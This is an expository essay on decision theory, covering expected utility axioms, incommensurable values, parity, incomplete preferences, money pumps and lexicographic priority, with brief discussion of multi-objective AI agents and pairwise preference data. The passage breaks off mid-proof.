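# Regime-dependent evaluation and the limits of scoring outcomes with a single number

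## What a single score assumes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, given its beliefs and values. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assigns one number to each possible outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Scalar evaluation means ranking options by one real number each, with higher numbers for better options.

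Critics of scoring outcomes with a single number point to values that seem to share no common measure, considerations that seem too weighty to trade away, and rankings that change with the circumstances of the choice. One response is regime-dependent evaluation, which uses different rules to rank the options in different kinds of situation. It isn't obvious that this adds anything, because a single score can reproduce a surprisingly wide range of rankings. One therefore has to know exactly when such a score exists before asking where it fails.

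### From a ranking to numbers

A preference relation specifies, for every pair of options, whether the first is at least as good as the second, without assigning numbers to either. A ⪰ B means "A is at least as good as B". A is better than B (A ≻ B) if A ⪰ B holds and B ⪰ A does not, and the two are equally good (A ∼ B) if both hold. Economists tend to read ⪰ as what a person prefers and ethicists as what is in fact better, but the mathematics is the same.

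A utility function represents a preference relation by assigning a real number to each option, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B (A ⪰ B). Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) illustrates this with three cans of tomato soup. A shopper who prefers soup A to B, B to C, and A to C can record those preferences by writing 15, 13 and 7 on the cans. Whatever numbers the shopper writes, the resulting ranking is complete (of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C), because the real numbers are ordered that way.

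According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences over a finite set of options can be represented numerically by a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive.

Scores of this sort are easy to assign and carry very little information. For someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the three drinks the scores 3, 2 and 1, and then, equally correctly, 100, 0 and −8. Only the order matters, which is why economists call such scores ordinal.

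The choice of scores matters once chance is involved. Suppose a café offers either a coffee or a coin toss between tea and milk. On the first set of scores, the toss averages 2, the same as coffee. On the second, it averages 46, and coffee scores 0. The ranking of the three drinks doesn't favour either set, so "maximise the average score" is a definite instruction only if the scores also record how far apart the drinks are. Scores that do this are called cardinal.

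### Lotteries and the four axioms

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found the missing information in choices between gambles. A lottery, in their sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the score 0 and Cardiff the score 1; these two numbers are a free choice. Now offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is close to 1 the traveller takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0 the traveller takes Bangkok. Somewhere in between the two are exactly as good as each other. Say this happens at p = 3/4. The lottery's expected utility is then

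3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4,

and since Bangkok is exactly as good as the lottery, u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

Outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale get their scores in a similar way. Suppose the traveller finds going to Cardiff for certain exactly as good as an even chance of going to Amsterdam or a fourth, better destination. Since Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, half of the fourth destination's score must equal 1, so it scores 2.

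This procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on the preference relation alone. Let L, M and N be any lotteries (a sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1), and let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

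- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. In symbols, L ⪰ M or M ⪰ L.
- Transitivity: if L ⪰ M and M ⪰ N, then L ⪰ N.
- Continuity: some mixture of the best and the worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. If L ⪰ M ⪰ N, there is a p between 0 and 1 (inclusive) such that pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For every N and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L ⪰ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ⪰ pM + (1 − p)N.

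A further technical assumption is that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is exactly as good as the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Some presentations list this as a fifth axiom.

For a finite set of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, the theorem is this. A preference relation over all lotteries on those outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

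L ⪰ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and pᵢ is the probability of xᵢ in L.

The proof generalizes the holiday example. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from worst to best, and the worst gets a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. Continuity implies that every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its score is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence then allows each prize in any lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble without changing how good the lottery is.

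For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes an even chance of Amsterdam or the three-quarters gamble on Cardiff, which is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single probability of getting the best outcome, and this probability is its expected utility. By independence, a higher chance of the best outcome is better, so ranking lotteries by expected utility gives the original ranking.

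The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that another function u′ represents the same ranking in the same way exactly when u′ = a·u + b for some constants a > 0 and b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates this with temperature scales, where multiplying degrees Celsius by 9/5 and adding 32 gives degrees Fahrenheit.

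The traveller's scale could equally assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, in which case Bangkok would have to get 4. On both scales, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff. That ratio is information about the traveller, but the claim that Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam is not, because it depends on where the zero is placed. The theorem doesn't justify comparisons between people either. Two travellers can have identical numbers even if one would love Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

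### Representing a ranking and producing one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a score can represent any ranking that satisfies their axioms. People often use the theorem to support a different claim, that the right way to reach a ranking is to compute a score first. The theorem assumes the ranking is already given, so this claim needs further support.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* identifies the extra premise needed to conclude from the theorem that a rational agent ranks lotteries by how good their outcomes are on average. The premise is that u, the function constructed from the agent's indifferences, is the agent's true utility function, which measures how much the agent wants each thing. The holiday example constructs u by applying the rule of expected utility backwards, from choices to utilities. The axioms don't guarantee that the result measures desire. If a traveller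 consults a horoscope and happens to make choices that satisfy all four axioms, a utility function can be constructed from those choices whether or not it reflects what the traveller wants.

Whether the premise holds depends on what utilities are, which is an old dispute. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Most philosophers favour the mentalistic interpretation. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that they should join economists in interpreting preferences behaviourally, even if they want explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, accepts that the theorems' bearing on rationality can be interpreted in various ways.

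Each reading has a drawback. If utility only measures preference, the theory can require consistency but little else. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of José Luis Bermúdez's book of that name, reports the objection that such a theory cannot restrict choice in novel situations. The traveller who has never thought about Dubrovnik has no utility number for it and can get one only by deciding how it compares with gambles on Amsterdam and Cardiff.

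If utility is instead a real quantity that one can consult before ranking anything, someone has to say what that quantity is. Hansson scores some modern philosophers (Russell 50, Popper and Quine 35 each, Sartre 20, Heidegger 1) but concedes that any such numbers will look arbitrary because there is no measure of goodness as a philosopher. Numbers are easier to interpret when they are amounts of money, as when a buyer would pay 500 dollars for one used car and 250 for another.

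The case for or against regimes depends on keeping the two claims apart, which we can do without settling this dispute. If a ranking breaks one of the axioms, no assignment of utilities represents it as maximising expected utility, so nobody can reach it by computing expected utilities. If a ranking satisfies all the axioms, one does, whatever procedure produced the ranking. A person may switch between several different rules and still make choices that one utility function reproduces. If such a function exists, a single score can represent the person's choices, but it doesn't follow that the person should abandon the rules and calculate expected utilities instead.

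### Which condition each limitation denies

If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them, completeness fails only if this leaves some options incomparable. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. Real numbers can't represent such a pair, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Decision theorists are fairly relaxed about the axiom's weakness. Hansson adopts completeness for convenience and calls it "often a highly problematic assumption". He also notes that gaps in a ranking are often harmless, since a shopper who likes soup A best needn't decide between B and C as long as A is on the shelf.

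Considerations that take absolute priority conflict with continuity. Suppose that avoiding death comes before any gain in money, however small the risk. Then there is no probability p < 1 at which a gamble between 10 dollars and death is as good as staying at home with nothing, and at p = 1 the gamble is simply the 10 dollars, which is better. So no mixture matches the middle option, as continuity requires. (With no risk in the picture there would be no problem. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 rank the three outcomes perfectly well.)

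Many people say they would refuse every such gamble, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill, which also risks death for a small gain. This is good reason to doubt that ordinary people give survival absolute priority over small gains. It is weaker evidence about what they ought to do, and about other candidates for priority, such as a moral prohibition on killing the innocent. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (Kirk, 2026) derives a priority for survival from conditions on evaluation itself, in games that failure ends permanently.

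The symbol ⪰ has no index for context, so using it assumes that one ranking holds in every context, whatever else is on the menu (the set of options available in a given choice) and whatever state the chooser is in. This assumption is not among the four axioms, and rankings that change with context violate it. Adding a subscript for context to ⪰ removes the assumption and allows x ≻ y in context c while y ≻ x in context d. No single function u can represent both rankings, because u(x) and u(y) are the same two numbers in c as in d. All four axioms may still hold within each context, in which case each context has its own utility function. The standard reply is to redescribe the outcomes to include the relevant feature of the context, so that "x in c" and "x in d" can have different scores.

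Transitivity has critics too, but there is a fairly direct argument for it. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and yet A better than C should be willing to swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, which leaves them with A again and less money.

### Other lists of objections

There is no standard list of objections to expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories names four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. But its general entry on decision theory, revised in 2025, discusses attitudes to risk and regret, incomplete preferences, catastrophic risk, and unawareness of some possibilities.

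Only some of the four challenges concern the scoring of outcomes. The challenge from incommensurable goods clearly does. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between a military career and the priesthood, which is difficult even when no probabilities are involved.

Infinite value raises two separate problems. The first concerns the score of a single outcome. If an outcome is infinitely good, as eternal life is in Pascal's wager, then any positive chance of it beats every finite prize and continuity fails. The second arises in the St. Petersburg game, where a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads and the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on toss n. Every outcome has a finite score, so the fault, if there is one, is in the summing that gives expected utility. The sum is 1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + …, in which every term is 1, so it grows without limit.

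Imprecise probabilities affect how scores combine with beliefs. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet that pays 100 dollars if a red ball is drawn to one that pays 100 dollars if a black ball is drawn. They know how good 100 dollars is compared with nothing, but the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. One proposed rule values each bet at the lowest expected utility compatible with the evidence. If winning scores 1 and losing scores 0, red gets 1/3 and black gets 0, so each option still has a single number. Other rules identify some options as permissible without ranking them all. Under those rules, completeness can fail because of the agent's beliefs, even though every outcome has a precise score.

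Risk aversion concerns the combination of scores and probabilities as well, and it puts pressure on independence. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Most also prefer 1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Write out the expected utilities and cancel what the two sides share. The first preference requires

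0.10·u(5 million) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1 million),

and the second requires the exact opposite. So no utilities fit both preferences, a result known as the Allais paradox.

A theory can allow these preferences and still give each gamble a single score. Lara Buchak proposed one in 2013 that changes the rule for combining the utilities of outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, the score is the utility of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the difference in utility between the two, where p is the chance of the better outcome and r describes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose each cup of coffee is worth 1 to a drinker and r(p) = p². An even chance of two cups or none then scores 0 + 1/4 · 2 = 1/2, while one cup for certain scores 1.

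None of the four challenges concerns rankings that change from one context to another. This is probably because each challenge targets a component of the theory (the utility function, the probabilities, or the rule that combines them), and all three components rest on the assumption that one ranking holds in every context.

### What a regime is

*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, denies that there is any universal scale of value. It proposes that people compare options only in terms of particular "covering values", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current states. If so, a theory of evaluation has to explain which standard applies when.

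A regime is a class of decision situations, defined by a stated condition, in which one evaluation rule applies. The regime boundary is the condition at which one rule replaces another. Formally, we divide the possible situations into classes R₁, …, Rₖ and assign each class Rᵢ a rule that yields a ranking ⪰ᵢ, which the agent follows in every situation in Rᵢ. The rules can differ in type, so one may be a weighted sum and another a strict order of priorities. The condition has to be stated in advance, since otherwise an agent could excuse any inconsistency by claiming that the regime had changed.

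A driver with plenty of fuel ranks routes by weighing time against tolls, and may pay two euros to save ten minutes. When the fuel light comes on, the driver first rules out routes without a filling station within range, then compares the rest by time and tolls. The fuel light marks the boundary between the two regimes. A defender of scalar evaluation will reply, probably correctly in this case, that the driver used one score all along, which included a heavy penalty for running out of fuel, and that the penalty made no difference with a full tank because no route carried that risk.

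## Values with no common measure

The driver's penalty for running out of fuel has to be convertible into euros, and it probably is. Other values are harder to convert. No single unit seems to measure both justice and mercy, or both a job's pay and how fulfilling it is. But incommensurable values like these are a problem for scalar evaluation only if they also make some options incomparable.

### Ranking without a unit

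In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang shows that options can be comparable even if the values behind them are incommensurable, meaning that they share no unit of measurement. Suppose that justice and mercy are incommensurable. A state that punishes crimes in proportion to their gravity serves justice, and a traffic warden who decides not to write someone a parking ticket shows mercy. The punishment policy is clearly better as a contribution to the state's political legitimacy, even though nobody can express the difference in units. Options that can be measured in a common unit, however, can always be ranked.

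Chang adds that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, which needs numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another. This doesn't seem to follow. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive those numbers from a ranking of gambles, so an agent with no common unit for justice and mercy can still have a utility function, as long as the agent's ranking of every gamble satisfies the axioms. The theory has a problem when the agent can't rank some gambles.

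The parking-ticket comparison depends on a particular respect, political legitimacy. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays calls this the covering value of a comparison, and argues that every comparison has one. Even chalk and cheese are easy to compare as housewarming gifts. The psychologists Walasek and Brown propose in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that covering values vary with a person's goals and current state. If so, a hungry traveller at a station kiosk might compare a sandwich and a novel as ways to stop being hungry, and after lunch as ways to pass the journey. Both comparisons are easy, but they give opposite rankings. The traveller could have a complete ranking under each covering value and no ranking that holds under all of them. Those rankings are close to a set of regimes, lacking only a stated condition for when each covering value applies.

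Fixing the covering value doesn't guarantee a ranking, though. How good a career is overall depends on pay, fulfilment and much else, and someone still has to combine these. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) examine the technical problem of combining dimensions that may be measured on different types of scale. Some may be ordinal, giving only an order, while others have an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, like degrees Celsius, or a ratio scale with a true zero, like mass. A person's well-being might depend on pleasure, measured on a ratio scale, and on the contemplation of beauty, which we can perhaps only rank.

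Suppose life X contains 10 units of pleasure and life Y contains 5, but Y is richer in beauty. If we score beauty 1 for X and 2 for Y and add up, X wins by 11 to 7. But scores of 1 and 20 would record the order in beauty just as correctly, and then Y wins by 25 to 11. We could avoid this by using only the order of the lives in pleasure too, but that would discard what we know about the amounts. We could also give each life a beauty score equal to the number of lives it exceeds in beauty, but that is arbitrary.

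Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no method of combining dimensions on different types of scale can satisfy a short list of plausible constraints. Hedden and Nebel deny that this rules out one life being better than another overall. They argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a conception of measurement and of how it limits the ways of combining dimensions. They don't defend a particular method, and suspect that no single one suits every concept. If they are right, an overall ranking is possible even for very dissimilar dimensions, though it may have gaps.

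### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for gaps uses an example of Joseph Raz's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Now add a pay rise of 1,000 dollars a year to the legal career. The argument has three premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
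2. The legal career with the rise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the rise is still not better than the musical career.

The original careers therefore aren't equally good. If they were, the legal career with the rise would be better than the musical career, since L⁺ ≻ L and L ∼ C together imply L⁺ ≻ C, but premise 3 denies this. Neither original career is better than the other, and they aren't equally good, so completeness fails.

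The argument needs only one improvement that is too small to settle the question, so it doesn't matter that a rise of a million dollars probably would settle it for most people. Few people would deny that more pay is better, other things being equal, so critics have to challenge the first or the third premise.

One objection is that we don't know which career is better. Suppose two sealed jars hold coins, and one jar is worth more. Adding a penny to the left jar wouldn't make anyone confident that it is worth more, yet the jars are comparable. Ignorance would therefore produce the same judgments that the argument relies on. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, responds with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much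 better off his mother would be if he stayed, the choice would still be hard. This is a good answer if the ignorance is about facts, but a critic can still say that the student doesn't know how much those facts matter, which better predictions wouldn't tell him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the linguistic objection that the logic of comparative words guarantees completeness. On this view, it's a logical truth that one of any two things is at least as good as the other, just as one of any two people is at least as tall as the other. If that's right, at least one of the three premises must be false, even if all of them look plausible.

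### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Even if the argument works, it shows only that the careers are not related in any of the three usual ways. Many philosophers call any such pair incomparable, so for them there is nothing more to explain. Chang calls two things incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them, and she thinks it is an open question how many positive relations there are.

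In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person finds that neither tastes better and concludes that the bowls can't be compared. We would say that this person has overlooked a relation, "equally good". Chang argues that we have overlooked another, being "on a par".

Chang's positive argument for parity compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that "equally creative" seems wrong. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. According to Chang, a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every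 sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument from the line of sculptors looks like the old paradox in which removing one grain never destroys a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. If "comparable with" is vague, Chang's argument most plausibly makes the same mistake. If it's precise, the argument either assumes its conclusion or fails to persuade anyone who doubts that conclusion. The objection seems strong, but parity could exist even if this argument for it fails.

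John Broome explains the cases by vagueness instead. *Incommensurable Values* (2007), an older version of the encyclopedia's entry, describes holding the musical career fixed and lining up legal careers from worse to better, say by salary. The musical career is better than the legal careers at the bottom and worse than those at the top. For those in between, neither verdict seems right. Broome holds that it's neither true nor false that these legal careers are better than the musical one, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

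His argument is roughly as follows. Suppose it were false throughout the zone that either career is better. Because "better" is vague, there would be borderline salaries between the top of the zone and the salaries at which the legal career is better. At a borderline salary, it would be false that the musical career is better, and neither true nor false that the legal one is. Broome thinks any such asymmetry would make the legal career better, just as the slightest tilt of a pair of scales shows which object is heavier. There would then be no borderline salaries, and the zone would have a sharp edge. Since "better" isn't that precise, the whole zone must be vague.

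This argument relies mostly on the comparison with scales. Chang points out that the comparison is plausible only for qualities that, like weight, come in units, and it's hard to believe that all values do. Several philosophers have also published counterexamples to the principle. A simpler argument for vagueness doesn't need the principle. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" have borderline cases, so if these explain the lawyer and the clarinettist, we needn't posit a fourth relation or a gap.

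The three accounts differ on whether a choice between the careers can be justified. Chang holds that a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, so the choice can be justified if the careers are on a par but not if they are strictly incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Amartya Sen the view that a chosen option need only be no worse than the alternatives, so choosing either career can be justified.

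For scalar evaluation, however, parity is as bad as strict incomparability, because real numbers can't represent either. Vagueness is a milder problem. One of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equal) may hold between the careers even if it is unsettled which one, so there could be many acceptable ways to score them and no fact about which is right.

### A set of utility functions

Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, showed that a utility function can survive without it in a weaker form. The function gives the better of two lotteries a higher expected utility, but it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody can tell from the function where the gaps are. Later economists, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok among them, solved this by using a set of utility functions. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, describes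 the members of the set as all the coherent ways of filling in the agent's gaps. For a set U,

A ⪰ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U,

with expected utilities in place of u when A and B are lotteries. If the functions disagree about which of two options is better, the options are incomparable.

Two functions are enough for Raz's example. Suppose the legal career pays 90,000 dollars a year and the musical one 40,000, with pay counted in tens of thousands, and that fulfilment can be scored from 0 to 10. The function u₁ gives pay a weight of 0.6 and fulfilment a weight of 0.4, and u₂ reverses the weights.

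| Career | Pay | Fulfilment | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 9 | 4 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Legal, with the 1,000-dollar rise | 9.1 | 4 | 7.06 | 6.04 |
| Musical | 4 | 9 | 6.00 | 7.00 |

Both functions rank the legal career with the rise above the one without. But with or without the rise, u₁ ranks the legal career above the musical one, and u₂ ranks it below. These rankings fit all three premises. The rise would have to exceed 25,000 dollars for both functions to rank the legal career above the musical one.

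Averaging u₁ and u₂ produces a single number, but that number doesn't represent the ranking we started with. The two careers were incomparable, yet they each average 6.5, an exact tie. With the 1,000-dollar rise, the legal career averages 6.55 and so ranks above the musical career. An agent may still have good reasons to choose by the average.

The same method works if the agent's probabilities are also unsettled. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms that yields probabilities and utilities together. The result is a convex set of expected utilities, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The value of a prize may depend on which state of the world occurs.

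### Two boxes and a dollar

Incomplete rankings raise a further problem when outcomes depend on chance. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced the standard puzzle. In Doody's version, an organiser tosses a fair coin out of the chooser's sight. On heads, a voucher for a skiing holiday goes into the larger of two closed boxes and a voucher for a beach holiday goes into the regular one. On tails, the vouchers go the other way round. The chooser finds the holidays incomparable, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. The organiser then adds a dollar to the larger box (Doody adds 20, but any small sum works). The puzzle is whether the chooser has to take the larger box.

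It seems so, because both boxes offer the same chances of the same holidays and one of them has a dollar on top. But suppose the coin landed heads. Then the larger box holds the skiing holiday and a dollar, the regular box holds the beach holiday, and the chooser doesn't prefer the skiing holiday and a dollar to the beach holiday. The same goes for tails. So the chooser knows in advance that they don't prefer what's in the larger box to what's in the regular one.

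Doody turns this into a proof that four attractive principles are inconsistent. Consider the larger box before the dollar went in:

- It offered the same prizes with the same chances as the regular box, so the chooser should be indifferent between them.
- Adding the dollar makes it better whichever way the coin landed, so the chooser should prefer it with the dollar.
- Anything better than one of two equally good options should be better than the other as well, so the chooser should prefer the larger box with the dollar to the regular box.
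- But nobody has to prefer one option to another that is certain not to turn out worse.

The set of utility functions gives a definite answer. If u₁ assigns 10 to skiing and 6 to the beach, u₂ assigns the reverse, and a dollar adds 0.01 on either function, then the larger box has an expected utility of 8.01 on both functions and the regular box 8.00, so the chooser should choose the larger box. Anyone who thinks both boxes are permissible has to reject this way of extending the set to lotteries.

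Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the dollar. In their example, the coin decides between careers as a lawyer and as a poet, and one of the gambles adds a dollar to the salary. Considerations of fulfilment give no reason to prefer either gamble, since each offers an even chance of becoming a poet. Financial considerations favour the gamble with the extra dollar, and nothing the chooser cares about favours the other gamble overall.

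The main opposing argument is that a fully informed version of the chooser wouldn't prefer the larger box, so the chooser shouldn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson answer with two bets on a fair coin. One pays a slightly better prize on heads, and the other pays the same better prize on tails. A fully informed person would never be indifferent between these bets, but before the toss we should be. We therefore shouldn't always defer to what we would think with full information.

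They also have a more formal argument, which starts from an apple, an orange and some poison. The poison is worse than either fruit in every respect, so it shouldn't matter whether heads brings the apple and tails the poison, or the reverse. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Now compare four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
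| G₁ | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G₂ | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G₃ | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G₄ | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each step down the table swaps the poison with one of the fruits and leaves the third state alone. The sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, lets us ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so each step leaves the gamble as good as before. By transitivity, G₁ and G₄ are equally good. They differ only in which of the first two states gives the apple and which gives the orange. So it doesn't matter which state gives which fruit, even if the fruits are incomparable, and the gamble with the extra dollar is better.

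People with Allais preferences reject the sure-thing principle, so this won't convince everyone. Still, the case for taking the dollar seems stronger than the case against. It implies that a gamble can be worse than an option even though none of its outcomes is. Francis and Gustafsson accept this and give the example of choosing between a job with 160,000 dollars and 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between two other jobs, one with 100,000 dollars and 55 days and one with 200,000 dollars and 5 days. If a day off could reasonably be worth anything from 1,000 to 4,000 dollars, the first job is incomparable with each of the other two. Yet it is better than the toss at every value in that range, because the toss averages only 150,000 dollars and 30 days.

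### Trading down

The traditional objection to incomplete preferences is that they can cost the agent money. Someone may judge that neither a legal nor a musical career is better, even if the legal career pays an extra 1,000 dollars a year. They may then swap the better-paid legal career for the musical career, and swap that for the legal career without the extra pay. Each swap is permissible, but they end up 1,000 dollars a year worse off than at the start. In a variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person finally pays to get back the career they began with. This is a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves the agent with a sure loss.

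An agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This policy, known as the Caprice Rule, allows the swap from law to music, but someone who has given up the better-paid legal career can't then take the worse-paid one.

An agent following the rule needs foresight as well as memory. A comment on *Why Not Subagents* discusses an agent that has a mushroom pizza, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and has no preference between either of these and anchovy. It can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it declines the first trade, it keeps mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. An agent that follows the rule and foresees the second trade will make the first. According to the comment, this agent still can't be represented as maximising utility, because its preferences remain incomplete.

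Under this rule, a clarinettist who never had the better-paid legal job may take the worse-paid one, but one who gave up the better-paid job may not. Both face the same two careers, so no score attached to the careers alone can produce this behaviour. A scalar evaluation would have to score the agent's history too. Broome, by contrast, thinks people may go back on an earlier choice, even if they end up worse off, as long as they repudiate it. He finds it puzzling to endorse both choices at once.

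Francis and Gustafsson note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. The pump in Raz's example needs an agent that ignores what it has already turned down. It's a good reason for an agent with incomplete preferences to keep track of its past choices, but it doesn't show that the preferences are irrational. (An agent that drops a plan because its regime has changed can lose out in a similar way.)

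### Agents that can't find a choice hard

Wang argues that current AI agents built to optimise several objectives can't recognise incomparable options. Designers have two basic methods. The first adds up the objectives with fixed weights, as when a self-driving car scores possible paths for safety, comfort and progress. This always yields a winner or a tie. The second lists the Pareto-optimal options, those that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. The list includes incomparable options, but also pairs where the choice is obvious. Wang's example is preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both of which can be Pareto optimal. The list also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones.

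As a remedy, Wang suggests giving the agent several reward functions with slightly different weights, much like the set of utility functions above, and having it treat a choice as hard whenever those functions rank the options differently. The limitation therefore lies in how people build these agents, and Wang accepts that it's probably fixable, though the proposal is conceptual and untested. Wang thinks resolving a hard choice by deliberation would be harder for an agent, because it would have to revise its own objectives.

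The argument excludes large language models on the grounds that they predict text in the role of a decision-maker and don't weigh real options. Many agents now run on language models, so this is a big exclusion, and not everyone would accept that description of them.

A related problem affects the data used to teach machines what people value. A common way to collect it is to show someone two options and force a choice. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show how this hides the difference between conflict and indifference. In their model, a person has several priorities, and the evidence for each option is added up separately. A person is conflicted when there is strong evidence on both sides, as when deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers. With almost no evidence on either side, as when deciding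 between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, the person is indifferent.

Suppose the evidence for the two options is 0.45 and 0.40 in the case of the people, and 0.03 and 0.01 in the case of the rubbish. Both differences are small, so a model that keeps only the difference will treat both cases as near-ties. The totals, 0.85 and 0.04, distinguish a person who is torn from one who doesn't care, but a forced choice doesn't show which state the person is in.

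Flanigan and Si simulated a learner trying to recover how much weight a person gives to each of five features. When the simulated people resolved their indecision by tossing a coin, following their top priority or favouring whoever resembled them, the error in the learned weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible. Decisions based on these weights were nearly optimal on average, but in the worst case they lost 17 to 39 per cent of the available utility range.

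Letting people report indecision helped a great deal. At one intermediate setting, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions. The simulations assume that people report indecision fairly accurately, which may be optimistic, since "I can't decide" is also an easy way to avoid thinking. Also asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent barely changed the speed of learning. Flanigan and Si see other uses for the distinction, since indifference shows where a person could easily compromise and conflict shows where a decision is morally difficult.

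## Considerations that take absolute priority

Someone who won't give up any of one value for any amount of another may find choosing easy. A ferry passenger might always take the crossing with the best chance of arriving alive, and consider comfort only when two crossings are equally safe. This passenger can rank any two crossings, so completeness holds, as it did not for the lawyer and the clarinettist. A single score may still be impossible, for a different reason.

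### A complete ranking without a score

The passenger's ranking is a lexicographic order, which ranks options by one criterion and uses the next only to break exact ties, as a dictionary orders words. Write (s, c) for a crossing with safety s and comfort c. Then

(s, c) ≻ (s′, c′) if and only if s > s′, or s = s′ and c > c′.

If there are finitely many crossings, they can be numbered from worst to best. But if safety can take any value in a continuous range, no real-valued function u reproduces the ranking, as the following argument shows.

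1. Suppose such a u exists. At any level of safety s, a crossing with comfort 1 is better than one with comfort 0, so u(s, 1) > u(s, 0). Between these two numbers lies an interval, Iₛ.
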